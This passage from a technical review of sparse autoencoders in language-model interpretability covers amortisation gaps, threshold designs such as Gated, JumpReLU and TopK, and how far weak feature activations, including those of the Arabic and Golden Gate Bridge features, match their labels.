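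Interference hurts detection more when a direction's strength varies widely. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the spread of strengths, F1 eventually fell for every kind of SAE. They say this is because weak but genuine activations are hard to tell from interference. That is plausible, because a direction with a strength of 0.5 adds a signal only half as large as the predicted standard deviation of the interference, so even a perfectly aligned encoder could hardly detect it.

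These results hold for data constructed so that every property is a direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a test that SAEs should pass before anyone expects them to work on language models. They also say they do not know how many features or how much correlation would be realistic, so their precision figures are not estimates for SAEs trained on language models.

### What a single pass cannot recover

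Some of these errors come from the way an SAE computes its activations. The encoder computes each feature's activation separately, so it cannot take into account that another active feature already explains the pre-activation. Sparse coding, a slower method, can do this because it searches for the best combination of features for each input. Given the decoder directions, it adjusts the activations over many steps to minimise the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. Statisticians call the encoder's approach amortised inference, because the encoder is trained once and then reused for every input. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's activations and the best available ones.

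O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that this gap cannot be zero for an SAE with more features than dimensions, even when the input contains enough information to recover every activation. They assume that two or more properties can be present at once, in any combination. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the encoder is always exactly right. When only property 1 is present, with strength 1, feature 1 must have a pre-activation of 1 and every other feature must have a pre-activation of zero or less. The same goes for property 2.
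2. When both are present, the pre-activations add up, because the encoder is linear up to this point. Feature 1 now has 1 plus whatever it receives from property 2. The correct answer is still 1, so it must receive exactly zero.
3. The same argument applies to every pair, so no feature can respond at all to any other property, even negatively.
4. That would require as many independent responses as there are features. But the encoder's input has fewer dimensions than that, so it cannot produce them.

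An example with three properties in two dimensions shows the problem. Suppose the properties' directions are 120 degrees apart, and each feature uses its property's direction as its encoder direction. If only one property is present, with strength 1, the activations are correct because the other two features have pre-activations of −0.5 and stay off. But if property 1 is present with strength 1 and property 2 with strength 3, feature 1 has a pre-activation of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and turns off, while feature 2 has an activation of 2.5 instead of 3. Sparse coding would do better, because the only way to rebuild this vector exactly from positive amounts of two directions is to use property 1's direction with strength 1 and property 2's with strength 3.

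The theorem is a worst-case result because it requires exact activations for every possible combination of properties. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it does not conflict with older proofs that a one-pass encoder can identify the right features with high probability on typical inputs. The probes on artificial data also show that telling whether a feature is active is easier than computing its exact strength.

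O'Neill and colleagues tested whether the gap matters in practice, using artificial data with 16 properties in 8 dimensions, three present at a time. When each method had to learn both the directions and the activations, the correlation with the true activations was more than 10% higher for sparse coding than for the SAE. They separately trained encoders directly on the true activations. The correlation was about 0.1 higher for an encoder with a large hidden layer than for the standard one, and the difference was slightly larger with 1,000 properties in 200 dimensions.

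They then trained three systems on vectors from GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 features: a standard SAE, an SAE whose encoder had a hidden layer, and a form of sparse coding that took 100 steps to find the activations for each batch of inputs. The standard SAE averaged 35.66 active features per token. In sparse coding, no value was exactly zero, so all 16,896 features would count as active for every token if "active" meant nonzero. Most of the values were extremely small, and after they discarded everything below 0.00001, about 18.56 features per token remained.

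The experiment does not show that half of the SAE's active features were unnecessary. Sparse coding rebuilt the vectors less accurately, with a normalised error of 0.070 compared with 0.061 for the SAE, and O'Neill and colleagues say that they had not optimised it for this scale. The tiny values probably have little to do with interference, because a search that approaches zero in small steps and then stops leaves values that are almost zero. Still, a cut-off that the researchers chose reduced the number of active features from 16,896 to fewer than 19 without changing the vectors or the directions.

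A more powerful method of finding activations does not always work better. On an automated interpretability test, features from the SAE with a hidden layer in its encoder had a median F1 of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the standard SAE, but sparse coding scored about the same as the standard SAE. The test generated its explanations from each feature's ten strongest activations, so it provides little evidence about weak ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a clearer failure in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose active features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. When the researchers packed the same directions into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the vectors better but detected the true features worse, because they had learned to use the interference to improve the reconstruction.

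### When interference turns a present feature off

In the simple calculation, interference is negative as often as it is positive, so it can also hide a property that is present. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would hide about 1 of the 50 properties present if all had strength 1. A weaker property, with strength 0.6, clears the same cut-off by only 0.1, so interference would hide it about 35% of the time.

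In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) looked for missing features in real SAEs by adding adjectives to nouns. For example, they compared the features active on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" with those active on the same word in "This is a yellow shovel". Across 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, typically 20% to 60% of the original features turned off, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss, and losses were generally greater in deeper layers.

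In Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google, many of the lost features were close to the cut-off. Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to earlier layers and found that up to about 60% of the lost features had been active there. On the noun, at the layer where these features were missing, about 80% had pre-activations near zero, and few were strongly negative. A small disturbance could explain such losses. But in Mistral-7B almost all of the corresponding features had clearly negative pre-activations, and in GPT-2 Small neither pattern dominated. GPT-2's SAEs also keep a fixed number of features active, so any new feature must replace an old one even without interference.

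In the simple calculation, one extra property of strength 1 changes a pre-activation by about 1/√640, or 0.04, in a model with 640 dimensions like Gemma 3 270M. That would turn off only features that were barely active. For interference alone to turn off up to half of the features, either a large share of them must have been that weak, or the adjective must change much more than one property.

Bolik and colleagues tested the idea by adding random combinations of up to 2,000 decoder directions to the noun's vector, scaling each combination to the length of the vector itself. When the directions were added in positive amounts, this severe disturbance turned off a similar share of features to real adjectives in some layers of the Gemma models. However, the losses were concentrated in the early and middle layers, whereas the losses from real adjectives tended to grow with depth. The random additions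 also affected the other models much more strongly than the Gemma models, even though real adjectives caused similar losses in all of them. Bolik and colleagues conclude that interference plausibly contributes to the losses but is not enough to explain them.

They also trained SAEs on artificial vectors with known directions. When they combined two properties, most of the expected features stayed active as long as the SAE was wide enough. This was a mild test because one extra property causes little interference, but the result suggests that interference alone does not explain the losses in language models. Absorption by more specific features may contribute, although SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed similar losses. The model may also represent a noun differently after an adjective, in which case some of the lost features were correctly inactive.

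## Thresholds built into the autoencoder

A standard SAE can remove false activations by making a feature's bias more negative, but this also shrinks the correct activations. Since 2024, researchers have designed several SAEs whose encoders have a separate cut-off, and these designs also change what it means for a feature to be active.

### One bias with two jobs

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate the problem with a toy model of a single feature. Let a be the dot product of the input with an encoder direction of length 1. When the feature's property is absent, a is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which stands in for interference. When the property is present, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. A ReLU encoder then computes

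activation = m(a − t) if a > t, and 0 otherwise

where m is a scale factor and t is the threshold that the bias sets, −b/m. The threshold determines whether the feature turns on, and it is also the point from which the encoder measures the feature's strength.

| Encoder | On when the property is absent | Off when the property is present | Activations at a = 1.5, 2 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, t = 0, m = 1 | 50% | almost never | 1.5, 2, 2.5 |
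| ReLU, t = 1, m = 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.5, 1, 1.5 |
| ReLU, t = 1, m = 2 | 16% | 2% | 1, 2, 3 |
| Separate cut-off at 1 | 16% | 2% | 1.5, 2, 2.5 |

With t = 0, the strengths are right, but the feature is on for half of the inputs that lack the property. Raising t to 1 removes most of these false activations but also halves the typical correct activation. Doubling m restores the average but exaggerates the differences between inputs. The last encoder outputs a itself whenever a is above 1, so it avoids both problems. Its activation function is called JumpReLU because the output jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off.

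A jump removes weak activations, but it doesn't make the remaining false ones easy to recognise. With t = 1 and m = 1, false activations in the ReLU encoder average about 0.5, half the size of a typical correct one. With the separate cut-off, they average about 1.5, three quarters of the size of a typical correct one.

The toy model also overstates how well the cut-off would work for a rare property. It assumes that the property is present half the time, in which case about 86% of the activations above the cut-off are correct. If the property were present in 1% of inputs, only about 6% would be correct. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say that they have not tested the model empirically and that it could be entirely wrong. They use it to suggest that activations near zero are so noisy in ReLU SAEs because a ReLU encoder has to put its threshold where correct and false activations mix, and because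 the usual sparsity penalty is low for small mistakes.

The penalty also shrinks activations directly. Suppose that a property has strength s, its feature has a decoder direction of length 1, and nothing else is present. The SAE does best by choosing the activation f that minimises

(s − f)² + λf

The minimum is at f = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. With s = 1 and λ = 1, the SAE's activation is 0.5, even though an activation of 1 would reconstruct the input perfectly. This underestimate is called shrinkage. In this simple case, every activation that stays above zero loses the same amount, so weak ones lose a larger share. With λ = 1, a property with strength 10 loses 5%, compared with 50% for a property with strength 1.

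To measure shrinkage in real SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues calculated how much they would need to enlarge the reconstructions to best fit the inputs. For ReLU SAEs on the output of an attention layer in the middle of Pythia-2.8B, the reconstructions were 15% to 22% too small. On the model's residual stream they were at most 9% too small, so shrinkage is worse in some parts of a model than in others.

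### Separating selection from magnitude

Konda, Memisevic and Krueger had noticed the conflict ten years before, in autoencoders for images. In *Zero-Bias Autoencoders and the Benefits of Co-Adapting Features* (2014), they observed that training tended to give hidden units large negative biases. They attributed this to each unit both selecting which directions take part in the reconstruction and setting how much of each to use. They proposed separating the two roles, so that a unit is on if w · x is above a threshold, and its value is then w · x with nothing subtracted. They used a threshold of 1 for all units in most of their experiments.

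Konda and colleagues applied the threshold only during training. When they used the trained units to classify images, they removed it and kept every positive response. They used sparsity to learn good directions and did not need a short list of active units. SAE researchers keep the threshold after training because they want to interpret that short list.

Gated SAEs apply the same separation to language models. For each feature, the encoder follows three steps:

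1. Compute the dot product w · (x − b_dec) and add a gate bias, b_gate.
2. If the result is zero or less, set the activation to zero.
3. Otherwise, multiply the original dot product by a learned positive factor, add a different bias, b_mag, and apply ReLU.

The feature in the earlier worked example had a dot product of 6 and a bias of −4, which gave an activation of 2. In a Gated SAE with a gate bias of −4, a factor of 1 and a magnitude bias of zero, the activation would be 6. A dot product of 3.9 would give an activation of zero, and 4.1 would give 4.1. Because both paths use the same direction w, the encoder is equivalent to one with a JumpReLU.

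Step 2 makes training harder because, like a count of active features, a gate that is either open or closed gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore train on the sum of three terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(ReLU(π₁) + … + ReLU(πₘ)) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

Here πᵢ is the result of step 1 for feature i, and x̂_gate is the reconstruction the decoder would produce with ReLU(πᵢ) as the activations. The middle term is a penalty that pushes gates to close, and the last term pushes them to stay open when the feature is useful for reconstruction. The last term treats the decoder as fixed so that the shrunken gate values do not distort the decoder directions. The penalty affects the final magnitudes only through the direction that the two paths share.

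This nearly eliminated shrinkage. At the same attention layer of Pythia-2.8B, the reconstructions were within about 1% of the right size. In many parts of the models tested, Gated SAEs also needed half as many active features as ReLU SAEs to reconstruct the vectors equally well. Correcting the magnitudes explains little of this gain. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a ReLU SAE and learned only a new scale and bias for each feature, shrinkage disappeared, but most of the gap with Gated SAEs remained. They conclude that Gated SAEs learn better directions.

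It is less clear whether Gated SAE features are easier to interpret. Human raters scored 342 features from Gated and ReLU SAEs as 0, 1 or 2, without knowing which type each came from. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The raters looked mainly for an explanation of each feature's strongest activations, so the study provides little evidence about activations near the cut-off, where the two designs differ most.

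### Learning a threshold for each feature

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs a few months later. They have no separate gate. The encoder computes each feature's pre-activation, z = w · x + b, and compares it with that feature's learned positive threshold, θ. If z is above θ, the activation is z. Otherwise it is zero.

The training objective is also simpler:

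‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Researchers wanted an L0 penalty all along because it is the same for an activation of 0.5 as for one of 50, so it doesn't shrink activations. But for a given input, moving the threshold θ slightly changes neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty unless the feature's pre-activation is almost exactly θ.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues solve this by considering the average over all inputs. If θ rises from 0.50 to 0.51, every input with a pre-activation between these values loses the feature. Over a large dataset there will be some such inputs, so the average objective changes smoothly. Its slope with respect to θ is

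(B − λ) × p(θ)

where p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, meaning how common values close to θ are. B is the average of 2θ d · (x − x̂) over inputs whose pre-activation equals θ, with d as the feature's decoder direction. It measures how much the feature reduces the reconstruction error on those inputs. If B is less than λ, the feature isn't worth its cost there, and training raises the threshold.

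The training code estimates the slope using only the inputs in a batch whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around θ. The width of this window, ε, is called the bandwidth. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that 0.001 worked well when they scaled the inputs to have a mean square of 1. With this bandwidth and a threshold of 0.5, a pre-activation of 0.5003 affects the estimate, but 0.3 and 2 do not. A narrower window contains too few inputs and gives a noisy estimate, while a wider one includes inputs that provide little information about what happens at the threshold.

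This method is called a straight-through estimator. The encoder keeps its hard step when it computes activations, and the training code substitutes an artificial slope when it computes gradients. The sparsity penalty sends a gradient only to the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder directions are trained only to improve the reconstruction.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed vectors better than Gated SAEs at the same L0, and at least as well as TopK SAEs (described below). Randomly chosen features from all three were about equally interpretable. But JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more features that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these features tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the features in an SAE with about 131,000, but they show that a feature with a learned threshold can still be active too often to match most concepts.

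### Keeping the largest pre-activations

TopK SAEs control sparsity by fixing the number of active features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adapted this older idea to language models and used it to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. For each token, the encoder

1. computes w · (x − b_pre) for every feature, where b_pre is a learned constant vector;
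2. keeps the k largest results as activations;
3. sets all the others to zero.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus an extra term that revives features that have stopped activating. There is no sparsity penalty to shrink the activations, and the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing k.

Because the features compete, whether one is active depends on the others. Suppose that k = 3 and that a feature has the following pre-activations on three tokens:

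| Token | The feature's pre-activation | Largest pre-activations of other features | The feature is |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 5.1, 3.4, 1.2 | on |
| Second | 2.0 | 6.0, 4.2, 2.5 | off |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.05 | on |

The first two tokens match the encoder direction equally well, but the feature is off on the second because three other features match that token better. On the third token, almost no features match, so a pre-activation of 0.1 is enough to make the feature active. If a token has fewer than k properties, interference can activate features whose properties are absent. If it has more than k, some features must be off even though their properties are present. An activation of zero is therefore weaker evidence that a concept is absent than it would be in an SAE with a fixed threshold.

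Any TopK encoder can make one feature active and another inactive when their pre-activations are almost equal. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) examined a TopK SAE that keeps 256 of its 2,048 features. The 256th and 257th largest pre-activations typically differed by 0.0001, on inputs scaled down by a factor of about 25. This SAE keeps an eighth of its features, far more than most, which probably crowds the values around the cut-off.

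Gao and colleagues nevertheless found evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious activations than ReLU features. They used a program to summarise when each feature is active as a set of short token patterns, then checked these patterns against other text. At a similar L0, the patterns for TopK features had more than 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU features, and at least 0.9 times the precision. Because the patterns are used to predict the feature, recall is the share of the feature's activations that fit them. This corresponds to specificity in the interpretability sense if the patterns are treated as the concept. The evidence covers only features that short token patterns can describe.

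BatchTopK relaxes the fixed count by keeping the b × k largest activations across a batch of b tokens, so one token can have more active features than another (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026, *Sparse but Wrong*). During training, whether a feature is active therefore depends on the other tokens in the batch. For example, with two tokens and k = 2, the encoder keeps four activations. If the first token has pre-activations of 5, 3, 2 and 1 and the second has 1.5 and 0.8, the first has three active features and the second has one. If the second token instead has 6, 4 and 3.5, the first has only one active feature, the one at 5.

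If the batch rule stayed in place after training, the features that count as active for one sentence would depend on the other sentences in the batch. To avoid this, researchers replace the rule after training with a single fixed threshold for all features, which turns the SAE into a JumpReLU SAE.

### What "active" means in each design

| Design | A feature is active when | What else the cut-off depends on | Smallest possible activation |
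|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | its pre-activation is above zero | nothing | any positive number |
| Gated | its gate value is above zero | nothing | usually well above zero |
| JumpReLU | its pre-activation is above its own threshold | nothing | the threshold |
| TopK | its pre-activation is among the k largest | other features on the token | no fixed minimum |
| BatchTopK in training | its pre-activation is among the b × k largest | other features and other tokens | no fixed minimum |
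| BatchTopK after training | its pre-activation is above the shared threshold | nothing | the threshold |

Even if "active" is defined in the common way, as "above zero", whether a feature counts as active depends on which of these designs is used. In the Golden Gate Bridge example, the Eiffel Tower sentence gave the feature an activation of 0.3. In a JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 0.5, the same pre-activation would give zero, so the feature would count as off. In a TopK SAE, it could be on or off depending on what else the sentence mentions. L0 and density figures from different designs therefore measure different things, even with the same cut-off of zero.

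Researchers sometimes run a TopK SAE with a fixed threshold instead of its ranking rule. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) uses such a threshold to copy TopK SAEs into a new design. The threshold came with a public release of SAEs and is the average, over many tokens, of the k-th largest pre-activation. With it, the SAE has the same average number of active features as under the ranking rule, but the number varies from token to token. If the threshold were 1.5 in the example with three tokens, the feature would be on for both tokens where its pre-activation is 2.0 and off for the third. The first token would still have three active features, but the second would have four and the third none.

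In their mathematical analysis, Yin and colleagues assume that the variance of the number of active features per token grows no faster than k. If the variance equaled k, then for an SAE with k = 640 the number would typically differ from 640 by about 25. They do not report how many features actually change. Their copies used a fixed threshold instead of the originals' ranking rule, and before any further training their reconstruction error was within 1% to 3% of the originals'. More than one set of active features on a token therefore seems compatible with good reconstruction.

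### What training tunes a threshold for

JumpReLU training moves each threshold towards the point where B = λ, at which the feature's contribution to the reconstruction just offsets its sparsity penalty. The training has no information about which concepts are present, so a learned threshold doesn't settle when a feature is really active.

This break-even point has something to do with whether the property is present. Suppose that the SAE reconstructs everything else perfectly and that d has length 1. If the property is present, an activation of size θ lowers the squared error by θ². If it is absent, the same activation raises the error by θ². When a share q of the activations at the threshold are correct, the average benefit is

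B = qθ² − (1 − q)θ² = (2q − 1)θ²

Setting this equal to λ gives q = 1/2 + λ/(2θ²). With λ = 0.5 and θ = 1, the threshold settles where 75% of borderline activations are correct. Under these assumptions, training favours features whose properties are present. But this share depends on λ, which a researcher chose, and an auditor looking for signs of deception might accept many more false alarms than a threshold trained for reconstruction would produce.

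The connection is weaker when the SAE has no feature for a property, because a false activation can then improve the reconstruction. In the earlier two-property example, a token had only the second property and its vector was (3, 4). Suppose that the SAE has no feature for the second property and that the first feature's encoder direction is d₁ = (1, 0). If the first feature stays off, the squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. If it turns on with an activation of 3, the error falls to 16. With any λ below 9, the objective is lower when the feature is on, even though its property is absent. The threshold depends on how much a direction helps rebuild the vector, and a direction can help because it overlaps with another property's direction.

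The thresholds are also hard to compare between features, for the same reason as raw activations. Yin and colleagues rescale each feature so that all of them have the same jump, and this doesn't change the reconstructions. A feature with a threshold of 2 is therefore not necessarily stricter than one with a threshold of 0.5.

Yin and colleagues' own design has no threshold parameter. It replaces ReLU with a ratio of two polynomials and sets negative outputs to zero, and training adjusts the shape of this function while keeping L0 fixed. When they started from ReLU SAEs, the function came to rise steeply but smoothly just above zero, much like a JumpReLU. In one of these SAEs on Pythia-160M, learning the new shape cut the reconstruction error by 35%, whereas further training with the ReLU shape cut it by only 2%. This suggests that a jump works well for reconstruction, but it is not evidence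 that the jump falls where a concept begins. They did not study interpretability beyond checking that classifiers trained on the features remained as accurate.

A learned threshold also does not always produce the L0 that researchers aim for. Baker and Li trained SAEs that add random noise to each feature's value before deciding which features are on. They gave their JumpReLU SAEs a target L0 of 256, and without noise these reached about 270. At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell to 122 and 203. Baker and Li attribute these drops to noise pushing values below the threshold faster than training can lower it. This cannot fully explain the results, because L0 rose to 331 at the next lower noise level. At levels below that, it returned to about 270.

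TopK SAEs kept exactly 256 features active at every noise level, but which features were active varied more than in JumpReLU SAEs. Baker and Li ran the same token through an SAE twice, with different random noise, and divided the number of features active both times by the number active at least once. At the lowest noise level, this ratio was 29% for TopK and 71% for JumpReLU. The JumpReLU set was also more stable at higher noise levels, even where it contained the wrong number of features.

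Baker and Li's result shows that the number of active features can be stable without the same features staying active. It doesn't show that ordinary JumpReLU SAEs miss their targets by this much. Baker and Li added the noise deliberately, during both training and testing, and it was random, whereas interference is systematic. They also used a one-layer model and describe the experiment as exploratory.

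The wrong L0 can change what the features detect, as well as how many are active. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created artificial data from five known directions at right angles to one another, with an average of two present at a time. The first tended to occur with each of the others. When they started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the features for the other four directions all absorbed some of the first. When the first direction instead tended to be absent whenever the others were present, those features absorbed a negative amount of it.

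The cause is the reconstruction objective. If two properties often occur together and the SAE can activate only one feature, it can reduce its average error by mixing some of the missing property into the active feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested a larger example with 50 directions, of which 11 were present on average, and limited the SAE to an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with all the correct directions and the same limit. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct directions are not a local minimum, so training will move away from them. Adjusting the cut-off later can change which tokens a feature counts as active on, but the features' directions remain mixed.

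An L0 that was too high also produced mixed features, though many features remained correct. A more recent training method brought the L0 of JumpReLU SAEs close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of λ values. The feature directions did not overlap, however, so there was no interference for the thresholds to filter out.

Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs on layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and found that the features worked best for recognising labelled concepts at an L0 of around 200. They argue that many public SAEs, which have an L0 below 100, are set too low. The evidence is indirect, since the best L0 for this task need not be the number of properties that the model represents. One L0 may not suit all features. At an L0 of 750, their measurements suggested that some features in Gemma-2-2B were on too often while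 others were on too rarely. JumpReLU SAEs recognised concepts better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, perhaps because each JumpReLU feature can have its own threshold.

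## What weak activations respond to

A learned threshold keeps activations that help rebuild the vector, whether or not the concept in the feature's label is present. Finding out what weak activations respond to requires reading the text that produces them. Anthropic's researchers did this for a small model in 2023 and for a commercial one in 2024. In both studies, weaker activations fit the label less well, but it is still unclear why.

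### Arabic script from weak to strong

The clearest measurements come from the Arabic script feature in the one-layer model, because a program can check text for Arabic characters. Bricken and colleagues estimated how much more likely each token was in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole, and used this score to decide which tokens were Arabic.

| Tokens | Share in Arabic script | Compared with all tokens |
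|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.13% | 1 |
| Feature barely active | 25% | about 190 times |
| Feature active at any strength | 81% | about 620 times |
| Activation above 5 | 98% | about 750 times |

The overall figure of 81% averages over weak and strong activations, which differ greatly. If every active token were either barely active or above 5, the barely active group would have to make up about 23% of the tokens to produce that average, and it would contain over 90% of the errors. The real feature has many tokens in between, but a fairly small number of weak activations can account for most of a feature's false ones.

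At the weakest activation level, only a quarter of the tokens are Arabic, but that is about 190 times the rate among all tokens, which is about 1 in 770. If these weak activations were pure noise, the two rates would match, so at least some of them must be responses to Arabic. The activations on the other three quarters of the tokens could still be noise.

Weak activations would be much less reliable as a sign of a rarer concept. The figures imply that an Arabic token is about 250 times as likely as any other token to make the feature barely active. If a feature for a concept that occurs in one token per million separated its concept equally well, only about 1 in 4,000 of its barely active tokens would contain the concept. For an auditor looking for a rare kind of deception, almost all activations at this level would therefore be false alarms.

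Some features appear to respond to the same thing at every strength. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes features that are active only on apostrophes, full stops, newlines or the word "the", and shows this for the apostrophe feature by counting the tokens in each activation range. By contrast, the coordinate of the residual stream that best represents apostrophes carries different information at different strengths. Counting tokens works only for features that respond to a small set of them, and it does not explain why some apostrophes produce weaker activations than others, or none at all.

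For less convenient features, Bricken and colleagues relied on human judgment. They divided the range from zero to each feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. They did this because neurons that respond to several unrelated things can look consistent when you read only the strongest examples. A blinded annotator, one of the paper's authors, then scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The rubric covered the annotator's confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it matched both the activations and the feature's effect on the model's predictions.

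The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals. Bricken and colleagues considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. Within features, intervals of stronger activation matched the overall explanation better than weaker ones, which makes the Arabic result less likely to be a quirk of one feature. But the annotator scored only about 2.5 intervals per feature or neuron on average, too few to trace how most individual features change with activation strength. The lowest interval is also wide. For a feature that peaks at 11, it runs from 0 to 1, so it groups an activation of 0.01 with one of 0.9.

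### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

No program can list every way of referring to the Golden Gate Bridge, so Templeton and colleagues used a language model as the judge. They asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than Claude 3 Sonnet, to rate how well a feature's description fitted the text on which the feature was active:

- 0: the description is irrelevant to the whole passage
- 1: it is only vaguely related, or related to a part of the passage away from the active token
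- 2: it is loosely related to the active token, or related to the text near it
- 3: it fits the active token cleanly

Opus rated roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features, described as the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Templeton and colleagues chose features with simple interpretations and did not present them as typical.

All four features' strong activations fitted their descriptions well, but their weak ones fitted less well. Almost all of the bridge feature's strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on references to other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. The transit feature responded strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. It responded weakly to text such as mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

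The researchers also tested the bridge feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. In every example, the feature had a higher average activation than any other feature. A clear reference to the bridge therefore seems to activate the feature strongly, at least in an encyclopedia's opening sentence.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert Aizi drew a less favourable conclusion from the same plots. He pointed out that Opus rated the text irrelevant to the bridge on the median token where the bridge feature is active, and he estimated by eye that under 10% of activations fit the label. He accepted that very strong activations correspond to the bridge, but objected to naming a feature after its most extreme examples. Another early commentator judged that only activations above roughly 0.3 to 0.4 could be trusted, and noted that few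 are that strong. That range applies only to the scale of the published plots, because activations are not comparable between features or SAEs.

Anthropic's description and Aizi's can both be correct, because most activations are weak. Suppose the feature is active on 100 tokens, with an activation of 10 on the 10 tokens about the bridge and 0.3 on the 90 about something else. Its specificity is only 10%, but the bridge tokens account for 100 of the 127 units of total activation, or 79%. Bricken and colleagues made a similar calculation for the Arabic feature, weighting each token by its activation, and found that most of the total came from Arabic text. The weighted figure describes what the feature mostly contributes to the reconstruction, but the unweighted figure is the relevant one for someone who knows only that the feature is on.

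Aizi's point about the median also limits how many weak activations can be explained as responses to related things. A passage about the Eiffel Tower is at least vaguely related to the bridge, since both are famous structures, so it should score 1 or more. If the median score is 0, related concepts cannot explain most of the bridge feature's activations, unless Opus often missed a real connection. Templeton and colleagues checked some examples by hand and found that Opus generally handled them correctly, but they did not report an error rate.

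### What could cause the weak activations

Templeton and colleagues list several possible causes of weak activations, including interference, graded confidence, related concepts, slightly wrong labels and imperfections in the SAE. Bricken and colleagues suggest that one such imperfection is a slightly wrong feature direction, and their DNA feature (discussed below) shows that the test for the concept can also be wrong. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about the text and a different interpretation of the 0.3 activation in the Eiffel Tower example.

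| Explanation | Text that should produce weak activations | What 0.3 on the Eiffel Tower sentence would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Text with many other properties, or a few very strong ones | The model is not representing the bridge |
| Graded confidence | Text that might be about the bridge | The model treats the bridge as a remote possibility |
| Related concepts | Things that resemble the bridge, with closer matches giving higher values | The model is representing a resemblance to the bridge |
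| Tilted direction | Text with one or a few particular other properties | The model is representing one of those properties |
| Narrow label | Text that fits a broader label | The model is representing something broader, such as landmarks |
| Faulty test | Text that contains the concept in a form the test misses | The sentence refers to the bridge after all |

More than one explanation can apply to the same feature. Its direction in the SAE could be slightly tilted and also pick up interference, and the researcher could have given the feature a bad label.

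**Tilt and interference.** A small tilt can affect weak activations far more than strong ones. Let u be the ideal encoder direction for detecting the bridge, and let v be the direction of an unrelated property, at right angles to u. If training leaves the encoder direction 10 degrees away from u, towards v, it is

w = 0.985u + 0.174v

Suppose the bias is −1 and each property has a strength of 10 when present. On a token with only the bridge, the activation is 9.85 − 1 = 8.85, compared with 9 for the ideal direction. On a token with only the other property, it is 1.74 − 1 = 0.74, compared with zero. The strongest examples would look almost the same as before, but the weak ones would include a second, unrelated subject.

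The ideal direction here is the one that best detects the bridge, which may differ from the direction the bridge adds to the model's vector. A large angle between a feature's encoder and decoder directions is therefore not evidence of this kind of error.

Better training could correct a tilt but could not remove all interference. A tilt towards one property makes that property recur among the weak examples, whereas interference from many small overlaps should produce more varied examples. Interference from a few large overlaps would look much like a tilt, however, so reading the examples will not always distinguish the two.

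Interference may also affect the language model. Templeton and colleagues suggest that overlapping directions could make it harder for Sonnet to represent a concept on exactly the right examples. A weak activation would then reflect an error in the model, but the text that produces it would not show whether the overlap affected the model or only the SAE's encoder.

Noise alone produces a rise similar to the one from 25% to 98% for Arabic script, so that rise doesn't show that the model uses activation strength to represent confidence. In the simple interference calculation earlier, specificity climbed steeply with the cut-off even though every property present had the same strength, so strength could not represent confidence.

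A better test would use text that becomes less ambiguous as it goes on. "The red bridge across the bay" might refer to the Golden Gate Bridge, and adding "in San Francisco" makes this much more likely. If the activation represented confidence, it should rise after "in San Francisco" and fall if the text instead places the bridge in another city. The researcher would have to check that "in San Francisco" does not activate the feature on its own, since the city is related to the bridge.

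The model can usually identify tokens that contain Arabic letters, so uncertainty seems an unlikely explanation for many of the weak activations on non-Arabic text. Exceptions include the many Arabic characters that the one-layer model's tokenizer splits into two tokens, because the second token means little without the first. The feature is usually active only on the second token, where the model has to combine the two to identify the character.

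**Related concepts and narrow labels.** The bridge feature responds weakly to similar bridges and other monuments, and seems to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks too. The related-concepts explanation fits all of these well. Similarly, the Hebrew feature in the one-layer model has strong activations that are highly specific to Hebrew, but its weak activations include other languages, especially those in non-Latin scripts.

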